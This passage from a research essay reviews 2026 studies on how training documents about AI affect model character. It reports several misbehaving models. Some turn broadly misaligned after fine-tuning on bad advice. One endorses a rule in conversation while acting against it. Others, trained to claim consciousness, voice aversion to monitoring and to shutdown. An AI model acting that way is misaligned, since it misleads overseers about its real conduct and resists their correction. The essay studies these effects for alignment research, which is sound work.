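Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. All the models became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pre-training consistently reduced the effect. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pre-trained on text about good AIs and then fine-tuned on the financial advice recommended "absolute censorship".

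The documents' effect wasn't fragile in general. It survived further fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

The failure is evidence against a single, shared representation of how the assistant should treat people that is also hard to change. If the documents had strengthened such a representation, we might expect it to resist the bad advice. But we can infer little about a shared representation that is easy to change, because the bad advice could alter it, and with it the assistant's behavior across many situations, even after the documents had strengthened it.

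The documents may also not have changed any such template. They were about AIs that could deceive their developers or seize power, and an assistant can refuse to seize power and still give patients careless advice. However, fine-tuning the models on bad advice to users also made them choose the bad option much more often in the dilemmas about AI, so the two kinds of conduct are connected. The assistant's overall character is an obvious candidate for what connects them, as the persona selection model would predict.

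It would help to know how many examples of bad advice it takes to change each model. The comparison used models that had finished fine-tuning, so a model that changed only after the first thousand examples could look the same as one that changed immediately.

### Endorsing a rule without following it

A later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), suggests why a small amount of bad advice can outweigh so many documents. The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which a dispatcher assigns ships to trade routes. For some models, the dispatchers in the documents followed a charter of seven rules, and for others they maximised profit.

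The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 decisions for which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. For one large model, the documents it had read determined what it learned from these ambiguous examples. When the charter and profit later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

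This influence was easy to override. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model trained on text about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the rules correctly and stated a preference for following them over making a profit, about as often as before.

Describing a rule also helped less than showing someone following it. In another test, the documents covered all seven rules but the fine-tuning demonstrated only five. Training on the documents raised the large model's rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

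Training on text about the charter made little difference to the choices of a third model, which was trained with reinforcement learning instead of example decisions. A version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

The two studies are consistent if descriptions of AIs affect a model's behavior mainly when later training examples don't contradict them. Post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment was mostly about other subjects, so it didn't contradict the documents. In the other study, the later examples included thousands of harmful replies, which contradict the idea that AIs behave well.

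The dispatcher results also suggest that interviews with models can be misleading. If we ask a model what it owes its users, it may repeat a description it was trained on, while something else determines how it treats them.

### How far a trained character spreads

Some generalization seems to come from nowhere, as it did with the details of Hitler's biography. But the amount of spread can be fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned five models to show a persona in one subject and measured how often it appeared in others. When the training could change every layer, the two rates often fitted a straight line of the form

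z(other subjects) = a + b × z(training subject)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.8, a persona that appears in 50% of answers on the training subject would appear in 31% of answers elsewhere. If training raised its share on the training subject to 84%, its share elsewhere would rise to 62%.

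For an unsafe persona, the slope b was steeper when training could change only a few early layers than when it could change only later ones. This may be because more of the network's later processing depends on the early layers, whatever the subject.

How far the effects of training spread also depends on which character the training applies to. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that the effects of fine-tuning under a particular system prompt spread more widely to other prompts when the character evoked by that system prompt was closer to the model's default character, measured by the distance between their persona vectors. Bringing the two characters closer beforehand made the effects of later training spread further.

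Both studies trained models on example replies, so their results may not carry over to descriptions. If they do carry over, a document about an ordinary AI assistant should affect a chat model more widely than one about a very unusual AI.

### Training a model to claim that it is conscious

In 2026, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarises the results. After fine-tuning, the models expressed aversion to having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these attitudes appeared explicitly in the training text. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

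The models nevertheless remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. Most of the attitudes that changed concern what the assistant wants from people, such as privacy, continued existence and freedom. Its willingness to help, which is closer to what it owes people, apparently didn't change much. If a single representation governed both what it wants and what it owes, we would expect both to change. But "cooperative" is a broad description, and a model could still do tasks well after its attitude toward helping had changed, much as an employee who resents being watched can still do good work.

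Ishikawa and colleagues examined conduct more closely in a related experiment with five small models. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers that expressed feelings, intentions and a wish to go on existing, using 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" They compared each trained model with a copy trained in the opposite direction, rather than with the original, because extra training of any kind tends to lower test scores. The comparison shows how the two versions differ, but not which of them moved away from the original.

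The models trained to express feelings treated users only slightly differently from their twins. On trivia questions, most of which came with an opinion from the user, they gave the correct answer 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more often. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", the Gemma and Llama models changed their answers 1.6 and 2.9 points more often than their twins, while the three Qwen models showed no clear difference.

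Ishikawa and colleagues interpret the trivia result as greater resistance to users who mislead the model. The evidence for this is weak, because the score also includes questions where the user gave no opinion or was right. Some of the training questions also asked whether the model feels resistant when someone rejects its opinion, so the training may have taught firmness directly. At least in these small models, the assistant described its inner life very differently after training but dealt with users in nearly the same way.

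### Descriptions of assistants and descriptions of people

Written descriptions can change an assistant's behavior in situations they don't mention. But nearly all the documents in these experiments describe what an AI does, wants or is, so they can work by changing the assistant's character without affecting how the network represents people.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents in which helpful AIs naturally develop empathy for nonhuman beings. It scored 77% on a test of compassion toward animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The first model was also trained on far more relevant text, about 5.1 million tokens compared with 0.19 million. Its compassion toward humans increased too, although the training was about animals.

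The documents about animals affected the assistant's compassion toward people, which fits a general trait of compassion better than a template reserved for humans. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, so the trait wasn't firmly established.

Kumar and colleagues' documents about the motives of people who use AI are much closer to statements about people, but they also imply something about the assistant's job. A model that reads about people using AI to exploit others may conclude that users are dishonest, or that assistants help swindlers.

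### Training on statements about people alone

A cleaner experiment would train a model on documents that never mention AI or recommend a way to treat anyone. The model would have to infer how to act from a statement such as "Most adults never check what an adviser tells them", whereas "Pangolin answers in German" states the behaviour. A conscientious adviser who believed the statement about adults would take more care, because nobody else would catch a mistake, while a dishonest one would take less. The model's response would therefore reveal something about its stance toward people as well as its beliefs about them.

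Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents stating that people rarely check advice and another on documents stating that they nearly always do. Two more copies would be trained on documents making the same claims about AI agents instead of people. The researchers would then ask each copy to teach a maths lesson, review code and book travel, using prompts that don't mention checking, and count how often it verifies its work and admits doubt. The table lists how the copies trained on "rarely check" documents are predicted to differ from those trained on "nearly always check" documents.

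| Who rarely checks advice | Template specific to humans | General machinery | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More care with human users in all three tasks | More care with human users in all three tasks | More care in some tasks at most |
| AI agents | Little or no extra care with AI users | More care with AI users in all three tasks | More care in some tasks at most |

The first row tests whether the assistant has a consistent stance across tasks, and the second tests whether that stance applies only to humans. The comparison with fictional characters would still be needed to tell general machinery from a template for any user.

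The documents would need to state the facts in many wordings and in different orders. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence saying that a certain man was mayor of a town didn't produce his name when asked to complete a sentence about who the mayor was. The researchers should also repeat the tests after ordinary post-training, because the effect of the animal documents faded quickly.

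A negative result would be hard to interpret. Web text contains far more about people than about AI assistants, so a few thousand documents might not change what a model expects of people. Before measuring the assistant's conduct, researchers should check that the documents changed this expectation, for example by asking each copy how likely a patient in a story is to get a second opinion.
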